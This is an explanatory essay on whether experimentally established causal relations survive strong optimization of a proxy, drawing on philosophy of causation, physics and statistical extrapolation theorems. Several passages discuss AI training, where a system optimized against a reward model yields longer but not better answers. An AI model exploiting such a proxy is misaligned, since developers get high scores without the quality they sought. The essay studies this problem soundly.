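# Does a tested causal relation still hold when an optimizer pushes a proxy to extremes?

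## What is the problem?

People often want something they cannot measure well, so they measure something close to it and try to raise that instead. A school that wants its pupils to learn tries to raise their test scores. A company that wants its chatbot to give helpful answers trains it to get high ratings from readers. The thing people want is the goal, and the measure they optimize is the proxy. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once someone pushes hard on it.

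An obvious defence is to experiment first, moving the proxy up and down in several places and under several conditions to see whether the goal follows. If it follows every time, the proxy looks like a cause of the goal rather than merely correlated with it. But it is unclear how much we can rely on these results when a strong optimizer then pushes the proxy far beyond the tested values. Philosophers of causation, statisticians, engineers and AI researchers have each worked on parts of this problem, often under different names.

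### Interventions and invariance

If C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. Philosophers who build on this idea treat causes as handles for moving their effects, an image that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Most of the difficulty is in defining "in the right way". It means by an intervention, which changes one variable from outside the system and leaves the other mechanisms as they were.

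In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), the philosopher James Woodward uses a drug trial to explain what counts as an intervention on treatment. The experimenters' assignment alone must determine who gets the drug. The assignment must not be correlated with any other cause of recovery, as it would be if the healthier patients all landed in the treatment group. It must also affect recovery only through the drug. A placebo effect violates this last condition, because hope may help patients recover when they learn that they are getting the drug.

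His other example is a barometer. Changes in air pressure move the barometer's reading and also bring storms, so the reading predicts storms very well. If a random number generator picks a reading and someone turns the dial to it and nails it in place, storms come and go as before, so the correlation, though real, is useless for controlling the weather.

Statisticians express the same idea in equations. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) describes a system as a list of assignments, each of which determines the value of one variable. An intervention on a variable replaces its assignment and leaves the others unchanged.

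A relation is invariant if it stays the same under some stated set of interventions or environments. On Woodward's account, a relation typically holds under one range of changes and fails under others, and it has to survive only some interventions on its own variables to count as invariant. He also warns that every relation, however accidental, is stable under some changes. If all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes, this stays true when Mars moves or China changes its leaders, but it becomes false when someone drops a penny into the pocket. A report that a relation "was invariant in testing" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers changed and by how much. A relation's range of invariance is the set of values and background conditions within which it stays the same.

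An environment is a setting that supplies data in which some parts of the system differ from other settings and some do not. For a drug trial, a second hospital with older patients is a new environment, provided that the drug still works on the body in the same way. The support of a variable is the set of values it takes in the data. If patients in the trial received anything from 0 to 100 milligrams, that range is the support of the dose. A support-extending intervention, a term from Christiansen and colleagues, sets a variable to values outside its support. New environments do not by themselves extend the support. A trial in fifty hospitals that never gives more than 100 milligrams has no data on a 500-milligram dose.

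### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in the United Kingdom in 1975. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). A later, looser wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

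Neither version explains why the collapse happens, and there is more than one reason. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term Goodhart effect for cases where optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, and they distinguish four forms. Scott Garrabrant illustrated them with basketball in MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that works on AI risk:

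- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Height helps in basketball, but the best player is not the tallest.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in conditions where the old relation no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together although the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising the proxy may leave the goal where it was. Someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller will be disappointed.
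- Adversarial: another agent with different aims exploits the proxy. Players who know that scouts want height may lie about theirs.

The forms often occur together. How much damage they do depends on optimization pressure, which is how far a search or training process moves outcomes from their starting point toward high proxy values. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, a regulator permits only states of the world in which the proxy is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold raises the pressure. They consider the problem especially critical for artificial intelligence because AI increases the available optimization power.

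### A worked example: fertilizer

An agronomist tests fertilizer on a crop at doses from 0 to 4 units per plot. She assigns the doses at random, so each dose is a proper intervention, and she repeats the trial on different soils and in wet and dry years. Ignoring measurement error, each extra unit of fertilizer adds 2 units of yield in every trial.

Yield is the goal. Fertilizer serves as the proxy, since a farm can read off and adjust the dose today, while the yield comes in only at harvest. Write x for the dose and consider two laws that might govern the crop:

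- the straight law: yield = 2x
- the bent law: yield = 2x − 0.5 × (the excess of x over 5)², where the excess is zero for any x up to 5

| Fertilizer x | Yield, straight law | Yield, bent law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 (highest tested dose) | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 14 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 40 | −72.5 |

The laws agree exactly on every dose that the agronomist tried, and they go on agreeing up to 5. Even the slopes match at 5, so there is no kink at which a careful observer might notice that something is about to happen. Above 5 the bent law has a penalty that grows faster and faster. An extra unit of fertilizer still contributes 2, but it now also costs about x − 5, and the two cancel when x reaches 7. There the yield is 14 − 2 = 12, the best that the bent law allows. After that, more fertilizer means less crop. By a dose of about 11.9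 nothing remains, and at 20 the sum is 40 − 112.5 = −72.5. (No field has a negative yield, so read that figure as a net loss: the crop is dead and the farm has to pay for restoring the soil.)

Under both laws, fertilizer causes yield, and the relation "each unit adds 2" is invariant over the whole tested range, in every soil and every kind of weather the agronomist tried. The bent law is one fixed formula for all values of x, so the law itself stays the same at high doses. But the shorter statement she would naturally draw from her trial, that each unit adds 2, stops being true above 5 under that law.

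The example has a philosophical precedent in Hitchcock and Woodward's *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003), which discusses a plant whose height is a linear function of the water and fertilizer it receives. They accept the formula as an explanation of the plant's height because it correctly gives the effect of some changes in water and fertilizer. They also describe its range of invariance as rather narrow compared with that of fundamental physical laws, and see no conflict between the two judgements.

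Anyone who has kept a garden will bet on the bent law, but because of what they know about plants, for instance that too much fertilizer burns the roots, and not because of the trial. A person who had only the agronomist's data would have no measurement that favours the bent law, and might well prefer the straight one because it is simpler.

### Is it a cause, and how far does it reach?

Two questions are easily confused here: whether the proxy causes the goal, and how far that causal relation extends. The barometer's dial does not cause storms, so turning it by any amount will not produce one. The fertilizer does cause the goal, but under the bent law that relation does not extend to extreme amounts.

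In practice these failures look quite different. Someone who is wrong about the barometer can find out from the first small experiment, within the ordinary range of readings. With fertilizer, small experiments can at first reassure someone who is wrong about how far the effect extends. Going from 4 units to 5 adds 2 to the yield, exactly as expected from the trial, but the sixth unit adds 1.5 and the seventh adds 0.5. A farmer who raised the dose one unit at a time and waited for each harvest would have some warning from these shrinking gains, but would have none if they went straight from 4 to 20.

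A relation can be causal and still fail just beyond the tested values, because Woodward's definition requires invariance under only some interventions. Part of the confusion probably comes from the lesson that correlation is not causation, which teaches people to distrust a correlation, run a proper experiment, and then trust the result. They are right to trust the experiment about whether the relation is causal, but that doesn't establish that the relation holds at values nobody tried.

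AI training raises both questions. A common method uses a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs and serves as the training target. Developers fit the reward model to human judgements of sample answers, check it on a fixed set of cases (the audit distribution), and then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies what happens when this last step goes too far, and describes a hypothetical case in which length accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

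The story becomes a case about reach if length really does help at first, because a full paragraph gives readers things that a single line leaves out. Developers could then deliberately lengthen answers, anywhere from one line to one page, and find that quality rises each time. They would be right that length causes quality in that range, but they would know nothing from those tests about answers of forty pages.

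Of the two questions, reach is the one that AI training makes newly pressing, because nobody picks the operating point. A doctor can keep to the doses tested in a drug trial, but AI training searches for whatever scores highest, and the cases that the AI system then produces (the policy-induced distribution) may look nothing like those in the audit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, relates this to the difference between interpolation, which is prediction between known data points, and extrapolation, which is prediction beyond them. It suggests that typical outputs are safe from the extremal form of Goodhart's law, but that optimizing too hard leads away from what is typical. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a mathematical treatment of the law, raises a similar worry that tests can miss nonlinear dynamics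 that matter only after deployment.

Suppose a computer program controls the fertilizer spreader and is instructed to maximize the yield predicted by the straight law. That law has no peak, so the program always chooses the largest dose the spreader can deliver. If the limit is 4, the farm harvests 8 and the program appears to work well. If the limit is 20 and the bent law is the true one, the straight law predicts a yield of 40 but the farm gets −72.5. A flood that washed the same amount of fertilizer onto the field would do the same harm by chance, whereas the program chose 20 because the straight law predicted a higher yield there than at any other available dose.

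## How far does an invariant relation reach?

Most relations that survive experiments hold only within limits, and those limits are much wider for some than for others. Woodward therefore treats invariance as a matter of degree. One of his examples is a spring that obeys Hooke's law, F = −KX, where X is how far the spring has been stretched, F is the force pulling it back, and K is a constant for that spring. If a pull of 1 newton stretches it by 1 centimetre, a pull of 2 newtons stretches it by 2. This proportion holds until the metal deforms. After that, the spring no longer returns to its old length, so the formula is wrong even for the gentle pulls it used to describe.

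Overstretching is only one way to break the relation. If someone heats the spring to a high temperature or cuts it with shears, the formula fails at small extensions too. The way someone stretches the spring also matters, because a clumsy pull can bend the metal while a careful one of the same length does no harm. Woodward thinks the possible disturbances are too many and too varied to describe briefly. Maxwell's equations, which govern electricity and magnetism, are much less sensitive to such disturbances. They fail at scales where quantum effects matter, but within their range they hold however someone changes the distance between two charges. In Woodward's view, the basic laws of physics usually fail either because a variable in the law takes an extreme value or because one of a few omitted variables moves away from some limiting value. Newton's law of gravity fails in both ways, in very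 strong gravitational fields and at speeds close to that of light.

Most proxies that people optimize are more like the spring. A chatbot's answer can grow longer because it contains another example or because it repeats itself, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect on quality. A range of invariance such as "from one line to one page" should therefore also include how the testers produced those lengths.

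### Why so little invariance is enough for causation

Woodward takes another example from Trygve Haavelmo, a founder of econometrics, who in 1944 described a driver testing a car on a flat, dry road. The driver can establish very accurately how the position of the gas pedal determines the car's top speed. The driver can then use this relation to drive at a chosen speed on that road, but the relation changes on a hill, in a head wind, with different fuel or after a mechanic cleans the spark plugs. The relation also stops holding if someone stamps on the pedal hard enough to break it.

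Pressing the pedal still causes the car to go faster, and any definition of causation that denied this would be useless. The same is true of many relations in social science. Eric Veblen studied how the *Manchester Union Leader*, a very conservative newspaper, influenced elections in New Hampshire between 1960 and 1972. He found that a change from below-average to above-average coverage went with a 22 percent increase in the vote for the paper's candidate. Woodward accepts this relation as causal if some changes in coverage would have changed votes in this way. He doubts that it would have held under a new owner who endorsed liberals, and he guesses that favourable coverage in the *Los Angeles Times* would help a candidate less, if at all, in neighbouring conservative Orange County.

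Woodward sets the threshold for causation at invariance under some interventions. If he had set it higher, neither the pedal nor the newspaper would count as a cause of anything. The link between invariance and causation depends on exact definitions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gives two sets of definitions for intervention, invariance and causal correctness, and proves for each set that invariance is a mark of causality under fairly uncontroversial assumptions.

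Hitchcock and Woodward add a condition that rules out some strange cases. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height h of a drop to the time t that it takes: h = at², with a constant a. They construct a rival by adding a product to the left-hand side:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

At each of the heights h₀, h₁ and so on, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the rival formula gives the same result as Galileo's law. It is wrong at every other height. The formula does hold under interventions that move the drop from one listed height to another, but Hitchcock and Woodward compare it to a broken watch that gives the right time twice a day. To exclude it, they suggest that an explanatory relation must hold for all values in some neighbourhood of the actual one.

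They set no minimum size for this neighbourhood, so fertilizer counts as a cause of yield if the relation holds at doses slightly above and below the present one. Someone who wants to let a machine choose the dose needs the relation to hold at every dose the machine might choose, which is a much stronger condition.

### Deeper explanations and wider ranges

Above the threshold, relations differ in what Hitchcock and Woodward call explanatory depth. One generalization explains an outcome more deeply than another if it is invariant under a wider range of interventions, and so can be used to answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They describe several ways this can happen. The generalization may hold over a larger interval of the same variable, or it may be less sensitive to how someone sets the variable. For example, a formula based on a plant's total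 water supply fails if all the water arrives on the last day of the growing season, whereas one with a separate variable for each week can account for the timing.

They suggest that the most fundamental improvement may be to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law works for drops near the ground on Earth, but it fails on Mars and for drops from heights that are large compared with the Earth's radius. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they give the right time of fall in both cases and explain why Galileo's law works where it does. A physiological theory of plant growth would improve on the agronomist's "each unit adds 2" in the same way, by describing what happens in the root at high doses.

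Depth and accuracy can conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences a simple formula fitted to data is often more accurate within its own range than the deeper theory, and they cite Cartwright's argument that the same is true in physics. A farmer who never intends to use more than 4 units may do best with the agronomist's formula alone.

The ranges of conditions over which two relations hold are easy to compare when one range lies inside the other. Woodward compares the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, with the van der Waals equation, which adds corrections for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. The van der Waals equation holds wherever the ideal gas law does and in some further conditions. But many pairs of ranges are not nested. One fertilizer formula might hold up to 10 units on clay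 and fail on sand, while another holds up to 4 units on every soil. Neither range contains the other, and Woodward concedes that his method then gives no ranking. Even for nested ranges, the method shows only which is larger, not whether either is large.

He therefore also considers which changes matter most, which depends on the subject. Economists care a great deal whether a relation survives changes in people's information and incentives, but little whether it would survive nuclear war or brain surgery on the whole population. The Phillips curve is an example. In many Western countries, from the middle of the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could raise employment by allowing more inflation. The economist Robert Lucas objected that inflation creates jobs only while employers or workers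 mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of what they themselves sell. Once they expect the inflation, unemployment returns to its earlier level. If he is right, a relation that had held for a century would fail as soon as a government relied on it.

*Invariance and Explanatory Depth* argues that no version of the comparison works. Counting interventions fails because every invariant relation holds under infinitely many of them. For example, if moving a gear stick by hand changes the gear, so do infinitely many slightly different hand movements. The paper also rejects ranking interventions by importance or variety, because one generalization can rank no higher than another on either measure and still give the better explanation, if the cause it cites is more closely proportioned to the effect.

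These objections are serious for a general theory of explanation, but less so for someone about to optimize a proxy. There are infinitely many doses between 0 and 4 and between 0 and 400, but the second interval is still longer. More importantly, the farmer needs to know whether the dose the machine will choose lies inside the range where the relation holds. A narrow range that includes that dose is more useful to the farmer than an enormous one that just misses it.

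### More systems or more extreme values?

In *Invariance, Modality, and Modelling*, the philosopher Andreas Hüttemann distinguishes two ways a law can be general. Galileo's law covers all freely falling bodies, whether stones, cannonballs or apples, and he calls this generality over systems external. The law is also supposed to hold for each of these bodies at every value of time and distance within some range. He calls this internal generality because it concerns the values of variables within the equation.

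One relation can apply to many more systems than another without holding under a wider range of interventions. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine one neural circuit that occurs in snails, humans and many animals in between, and another that occurs in a single species of snail. The laws of the widespread circuit apply to far more animals, but both sets of laws might hold under exactly the same interventions on the neurons. Woodward makes the same point about springs. We can't learn how far any one spring will stretch from the fact that a million springs obey the same formula.

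Whether a relation holds under strong optimization depends on its internal generality. Checking a reward model on fifty subjects instead of five, with answers no longer than before, is like adding hospitals to a drug trial without raising the dose. The larger test is still worth having, since a relation that changes with the subject would be a poor target even for mild optimization. But it only provides evidence that the relation holds across systems, not that it would hold for longer answers.

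Hüttemann argues that we can find out about invariance in the same way as we find out about dependence. To learn whether a pendulum's period depends on its mass, an experimenter changes the mass and times the swing. To learn whether Hooke's law holds at some extension, the experimenter stretches the spring that far and measures the force. This method works only for values that someone can reach and would dare to test.

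He also observes that the range of a law depends on how much precision its user demands. Galileo's law treats gravity as constant, although gravity weakens with height. It is about 0.1 percent weaker at 3.2 kilometres above the ground than at the surface, and about 1 percent weaker at 32 kilometres. Air resistance aside, a user who accepts a 1 percent error in the strength of gravity can therefore rely on the law up to ten times as high as a user who accepts only 0.1 percent. The user chooses the tolerance, but the height at which the error exceeds it is then a fact about the world. A report that a proxy "tracks the goal up to X" is similarly incomplete unless it states how much error the testers were willing to accept.

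### Are laws with exceptions false or empty?

When people know that a relation has exceptions but cannot list them, they often add "ceteris paribus", meaning "other things being equal". Economists regularly do this, for example when they say that, ceteris paribus, the price of a product rises with demand if supply stays constant.

Many philosophers have objected to ceteris paribus laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), philosophers traditionally took laws to be true universal statements that also cover cases that have not arisen. By this standard, "all bodies fall according to Galileo's formula" is false, because a stone sinking in water does not. Adding "ceteris paribus" removes the counterexample, but the critics think it also removes the content. Their complaint, as reported in *ceteris paribus laws*, is that "All Fs are Gs, ceteris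 paribus" may amount to no more than "All Fs are Gs, unless not".

The danger is practical as well as logical. Suppose the agronomist concludes that each unit of fertilizer adds 2 to the yield, other things being equal. The farm then spreads 20 units and the crop dies. She can keep her law by saying that other things were not equal, since the roots had burned, but the farm could not have used that law to predict that 20 units would kill the crop.

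One reply is that the clause stands for a definite condition that would make the law exceptionless, even if nobody can yet write it down. Jerry Fodor, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey have defended versions of this view, which Woodward calls the completer account because the missing condition completes the law. He objects that absurd claims have completers too. His example is the claim that all people with normal brains speak English with a southern American accent. If determinism is true, some very complicated set of conditions (growing up among southerners, and so on) guarantees the accent in anyone with a normal brain who meets them. In any case, a condition that nobody can describe doesn't help someone decide how far to push a variable.

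Woodward himself would leave the law as it is and describe its range separately, as scientists learn it piece by piece. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each gene of a pair has an equal chance of ending up in a sperm or egg cell. The law doesn't specify where it fails, but the geneticist L. C. Dunn found that a gene for taillessness in house mice violates it. Political scientists have learned that models of rational self-interest do better for party leaders, for whom the stakes are high, than for ordinary voters. Engineers also keep a law separate from its range when they issue an aircraft with an envelope of permitted speeds and loads.

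This answers the charge that the law is empty, since both the law and the statement of its range could be found to be wrong. Woodward adds that the range may stay vague, because a scientist explaining a particular case needs to know only that the case lies inside it. A nineteenth-century physicist could explain a great deal with Maxwell's equations while holding false beliefs about where they break down. But this works only when the case is fixed. An optimizer changes the case and can move it outside the range, so vagueness about where the range ends becomes the main source of risk.

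Cartwright draws a more radical conclusion from the exceptions. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she argues that regular behaviour arises only where parts with stable capacities sit in a stable arrangement, shielded from outside disturbance, which she calls a nomological machine. The solar system is one because so little disturbs the planets, and experimenters build others in the laboratory. If someone drops a banknote in a windy square, she sees no good reason to believe that the laws of mechanics govern its path, since nobody has a model that covers the wind. Most physicists would answer that the laws do govern the banknote and the calculation is just too hard to do. On either view, a relation between a proxy and its target that was measured under shielding needs fresh evidence once the shielding is gone, and strong optimization may well remove it. For instance, the agronomist's careful irrigation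 may have kept the roots from burning.

According to Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, Sandra Mitchell prefers to replace the sharp line between laws and accidents with a "continuum of contingency". She ranks generalizations by how stable the conditions behind them are across space and time. The conservation of mass-energy is near one end, "all the coins in Goodman's pockets are copper" is near the other, and Mendel's laws are somewhere between. Woodward shares her preference for degrees but thinks she measures the wrong kind of stability. Two effects of a common cause, like the barometer's reading and the storm, may go together in many places for a very long time, yet the relation fails when someone intervenes to change one of them. He is right, at least where the purpose is control. A proxy may have been reliable across many changes in conditions without ever having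 been tested under the change that matters for control, someone deliberately raising it.

### Can physicists tell in advance where a theory will fail?

Neither the ideal gas law nor Newton's mechanics turned out to hold under all conditions. Thomas Andrews's experiments on carbon dioxide in the 1860s revealed large departures from the gas law, and Johannes van der Waals published a modified equation in 1873. One clue that Newton's mechanics had limits was Mercury's orbit, which turns 43 seconds of arc (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than his theory predicts.

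Later theories let us calculate the size of the errors. The gas figures below compare the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation, using standard constants for carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin. They are estimates, because the van der Waals equation is itself an approximation. The momentum figures compare Newton's formula, mass times velocity, with Einstein's.

| Older law | Condition | Error of the older law |
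|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law: pressure | 1 mole in 24.9 litres (about 1 bar) | 0.4% too high |
| | 1 mole in 1 litre | 11% too high |
| | 1 mole in 0.25 litres | 61% too high |
| Newton: momentum | 30 km/s, the Earth's speed in its orbit | about 5 parts in a billion too low |
| | 10% of the speed of light | 0.5% too low |
| | 50% of the speed of light | 13% too low |
| | 90% of the speed of light | 56% too low |

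No one could have produced this table from the older laws. The equation PV = nRT contains no molecular size to compare the gas's volume with. Newton's laws contain no reference speed above which an object counts as fast. Likewise, the formula "yield = 2x" contains no dose at which it might stop holding.

Physicists now have theories that do better in this respect. An effective field theory describes particles at low energies and deliberately leaves out whatever happens above some higher energy, Λ. The omitted physics still has small effects at low energies, and a typical calculation includes them as a series of corrections:

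result = main term × [1 + c₁(E/Λ)² + c₂(E/Λ)⁴ + …]

E is the energy of the process, and the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on are unknown numbers that physicists usually expect to be roughly 1. The first correction is therefore about 1 percent at a tenth of Λ and about 25 percent at half of Λ. At Λ, every term is about as large as the one before, and the series is useless. A physicist who knows Λ can therefore estimate the error at any energy below it without knowing the omitted physics.

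Λ is hard to know. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive beta decay makes a good test, because physicists later found out what it had left out. In the theory, four particles meet at a single point, and one measured constant sets how strongly they interact. The calculated probability of an interaction in a collision grows with energy, and at several hundred GeV it exceeds 100 percent (a proton's mass corresponds to about one GeV). That is impossible, so Fermi's theory, unlike Newton's mechanics, can be used to work out an energy by which it must fail.

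In fact, Fermi's theory failed at a much lower energy. The particles exchange another particle, the W boson, which physicists at CERN discovered in 1983, rather than meeting at a single point. The W boson's mass corresponds to about 80 GeV, and Fermi's formula is badly wrong for processes at that energy. Someone who had trusted the theory up to the point of contradiction would have been wrong over most of the range.

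The gap exists because Fermi's constant depends only on the ratio of the W boson's interaction strength to its mass. A light boson that interacts weakly and a heavy one that interacts strongly can give the same constant, and so almost the same results at low energies, but the theory fails at a different energy in each case. Measuring the first correction in the series would distinguish the two. For the decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, that correction is about one part in a million, which was far too small to measure in Fermi's day.

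Better measurements can in principle close such a gap, but only because the corrections in an effective field theory are present at every energy, even where they are tiny. The penalty in the bent fertilizer law has no effect in the tested range, so better measurements there would not reveal it. Long experience supports the assumption that nature's corrections are gradual, but tests inside a range cannot establish it on their own, however many are run.

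Physicists widely expect general relativity to break down too, at around the Planck length (some 10⁻³⁵ metres), where quantum effects on gravity should become important. No experiment has come anywhere near this scale. If Fermi's theory is any guide, general relativity must fail by the time distances shrink to the Planck length, but it could fail at much larger distances if undiscovered physics lies in between.

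## Why can tests inside a range not settle what happens outside it?

Christiansen and colleagues proved that someone who knows a causal relation exactly at every value in the tested range can still be wrong by any amount outside it. Limiting that error requires an assumption about the shape of the relation. Similarly, physicists might not learn where general relativity breaks down by testing it more at ordinary distances.

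### How statisticians set up the problem

Suppose a school wants to predict test scores from the hours its pupils study. Call the hours X and the score Y, and let H stand for things nobody has recorded, such as motivation. In the model that Christiansen and colleagues use, the score follows the assignment

Y := f(X) + ξ

Here f is the causal function, the part of the score that study itself produces, and ξ covers everything else and averages zero. H can affect both X and ξ, which statisticians call hidden confounding. For example, motivated pupils may study longer and also do better for other reasons, so a curve fitted to the raw data can be steeper than f.

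An intervention on X does not change f or ξ. The school may not know which intervention is coming, so the theory uses a set of possible interventions. The set is support-extending if at least one intervention in it extends the support, and support-reducing otherwise. If pupils in the data studied anywhere from 0 to 10 hours a week, requiring everyone to study 6 hours stays within the support, and requiring 40 hours extends it.

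A predictor is a function f̂ that turns hours into a predicted score. Its risk under one intervention is the average squared error, E[(Y − f̂(X))²], and its worst-case risk is the highest risk under any intervention in the set. Even a perfect predictor would have some risk, because ξ varies from pupil to pupil. A predictor is therefore judged by its excess worst-case risk, which is its worst-case risk minus the lowest worst-case risk that anyone who knew the true model could achieve.

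Many different models can produce exactly the same data, and the school cannot tell which is true. Christiansen and colleagues therefore ask for a predictor whose excess is close to zero in every model that fits the data. If the interventions are support-reducing and do not let H influence X in new ways, knowing f on the tested values is enough to find such a predictor.

### Bending the curve where nobody has looked

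Support-extending interventions are different. The central negative result, Proposition 4.7, allows f to be any continuous function, which for a single variable means any curve that one can draw without lifting the pen. It also supposes that the interventions reach a whole region outside the support and not just isolated points. Write P(M) for the data that a model M produces. Then for every continuous predictor f̂ and every number c > 0, there is a model M′ with P(M′) = P(M) in which

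worst-case risk of f̂ − lowest achievable worst-case risk ≥ c

For any prediction the school makes and any size of error, some model fits all the data but implies that the prediction is off by at least that much.

The proof is short. Choose a region B outside the tested values that one of the interventions reaches with some probability p. Now define a second causal function that equals f at every tested value and equals f̂ + γ inside B, and join the two parts with any continuous curve. Nothing else in the model changes. The original data contain no value of X outside the support, so both models produce the same data. Inside B, however, the predictor is wrong by γ, apart from the noise. If v is the variance of ξ, it is enough to set

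γ = (√(2v + c) + √v) / √p

If the noise variance is 1, the intervention always lands in B and the target is c = 100, the curve has to differ from the prediction by about 11.1. If the intervention lands in B only one time in ten, the difference has to be about 35.1. A continuous curve can rise or fall without limit, so c can be as large as we like. The published proof adds γ, which makes the true outcome better than predicted. Subtracting γ works just as well, and that case is the dangerous one for anyone pushing up a proxy, because the true outcome is then worse than predicted.

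The theorem holds even if f is known exactly at all tested values, with no sampling error and no remaining doubt about confounding, which no real experiment achieves. The school could therefore test a million more pupils at between 0 and 10 hours and learn nothing about 40 hours that it could not have assumed beforehand. Collecting data on a variable with no natural upper limit would not solve the problem, because, as Christiansen and colleagues point out, any finite set of data lies within some bounded region.

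Requiring the curve to be smooth does not constrain it outside the range either, unless we also limit how fast it can change. For example, the function e^(−1/(x − 10)), set to zero for all x up to 10, is smooth because its slope, the slope of its slope and so on are all zero at 10. Adding a large negative multiple of this function to f gives a smooth curve that matches f up to 10 but eventually falls as far as we like.

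Proposition 4.7 is about which models are possible, not which are likely. People often have excellent reasons to reject the bent model, but those reasons must come from something other than the tests.

### Knowing the last step but not the first

Schools can't directly set how long pupils study. They set homework, and pupils respond to it. Christiansen and colleagues cover this case by adding an upstream variable A, here the homework load, which affects the score only through X:

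X := g(A) + ξ′

where ξ′ is the part of study time that homework does not determine. Suppose the school knows that the score is a linear function of study time, so that the last causal step cannot bend. The response g may still be any continuous function, and nobody has observed it beyond the loads tried so far.

Suppose also that each hour of study adds 5 points to a pupil's score, measured from some baseline. The motivated half study one hour more than is typical and score 2 points more than their hours alone would give. The other half study one hour less and score 2 points less. Under the homework loads tried so far, the typical amount of study is 1 hour, so the motivated pupils study for 2 hours and score 12, and the others do not study and score −2.

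The causal slope of 5 predicts scores of 10 and 0. Both predictions are off by 2, so its mean squared error is 4. A slope of 6 predicts 12 and 0, which is right for the motivated half, and its mean squared error is 2. The steeper slope fits better because long hours are also a sign of motivation.

Then the school sets a load nobody has tried, and typical study rises to 10 hours. The motivated pupils study for 11 hours and score 57, while the others study for 9 hours and score 43. The slope of 6 now predicts 66 and 54, with a mean squared error of 101. The causal slope's predictions are still off by 2, so its mean squared error is still 4. If typical study had stayed at 1 hour, the slope of 6 would still have been the better choice. The school cannot know which slope will do better without knowing g at the new load.

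More generally, Proposition 4.9 shows that if there is hidden confounding and g may be any continuous function, no predictor comes close to the best achievable risk in every model that fits the data. For any predictor other than the causal function, the excess over that risk can be arbitrarily large. The causal function is safer, since its error stays the same however far X moves.

This safety helps only someone who can observe X before predicting Y. If the school must choose the homework load first, it has to predict the average score from the load alone, and that average is 5 × g(A). It could be 5 points if average study time stays at 1 hour, 50 if it rises to 10, and 0 if the pupils stop studying. Knowing exactly how many points an hour of study adds doesn't narrow this range. AI developers face a similar problem, since they choose a training target but not the trained system's answers.

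### Two models with the same averages

*Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) reverses the arrangement. In its model, an action A shifts an intermediate quantity Z linearly, random noise V shifts Z further, and the outcome Y depends on Z through a function that may have any shape. One intended application is reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. A would be the system's action, Z the hidden state of its surroundings, and Y the reward.

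Their Proposition 1 concerns an experimenter who records only each action and its average outcome. The proof consists of two models in which Z = V − A and every observed action lies between 0 and 1. In the first model, the outcome is one point higher whenever Z lies between −1 and 1. In the second, the range is −2 to 0, and the noise V has a different distribution.

An action a earns the point if V falls between a − 1 and a + 1 in the first model, or between a − 2 and a in the second. Both intervals have width 2, and for every observed action the noise has a constant density of 1/12 across them. The average outcome is therefore 2 × 1/12 = 1/6 for every observed action in both models. The experimenter sees a flat line and may well conclude that the action makes no difference.

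For actions between −3 and −2, the first model still gives 1/6. In the second model, these actions depend on values of V where the density is only 1/24, so the average falls to 1/12. (The published proof takes the wrong piece of the first density at this step, but the models do differ and the conclusion stands.)

Neither model needs hidden confounding. The experimenter could have assigned the actions at random and obtained correct estimates for the observed actions. But averages for actions and outcomes are not enough to determine what happens in between. The same paper describes conditions under which data on the intermediate step make prediction possible.

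### Goodman's emeralds

Nelson Goodman described a similar problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), using an invented colour word, "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. All the emeralds examined so far are green and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald examined after t should be green according to the first statement and blue according to the second.

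A curve that bends just beyond the data is like Goodman's "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a time t and otherwise blue, except that the curve changes at a dose or a number of hours instead of a date. "Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition mentions a time, but Goodman showed that this depends on which words we start with. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before t and otherwise green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem contrived to them.

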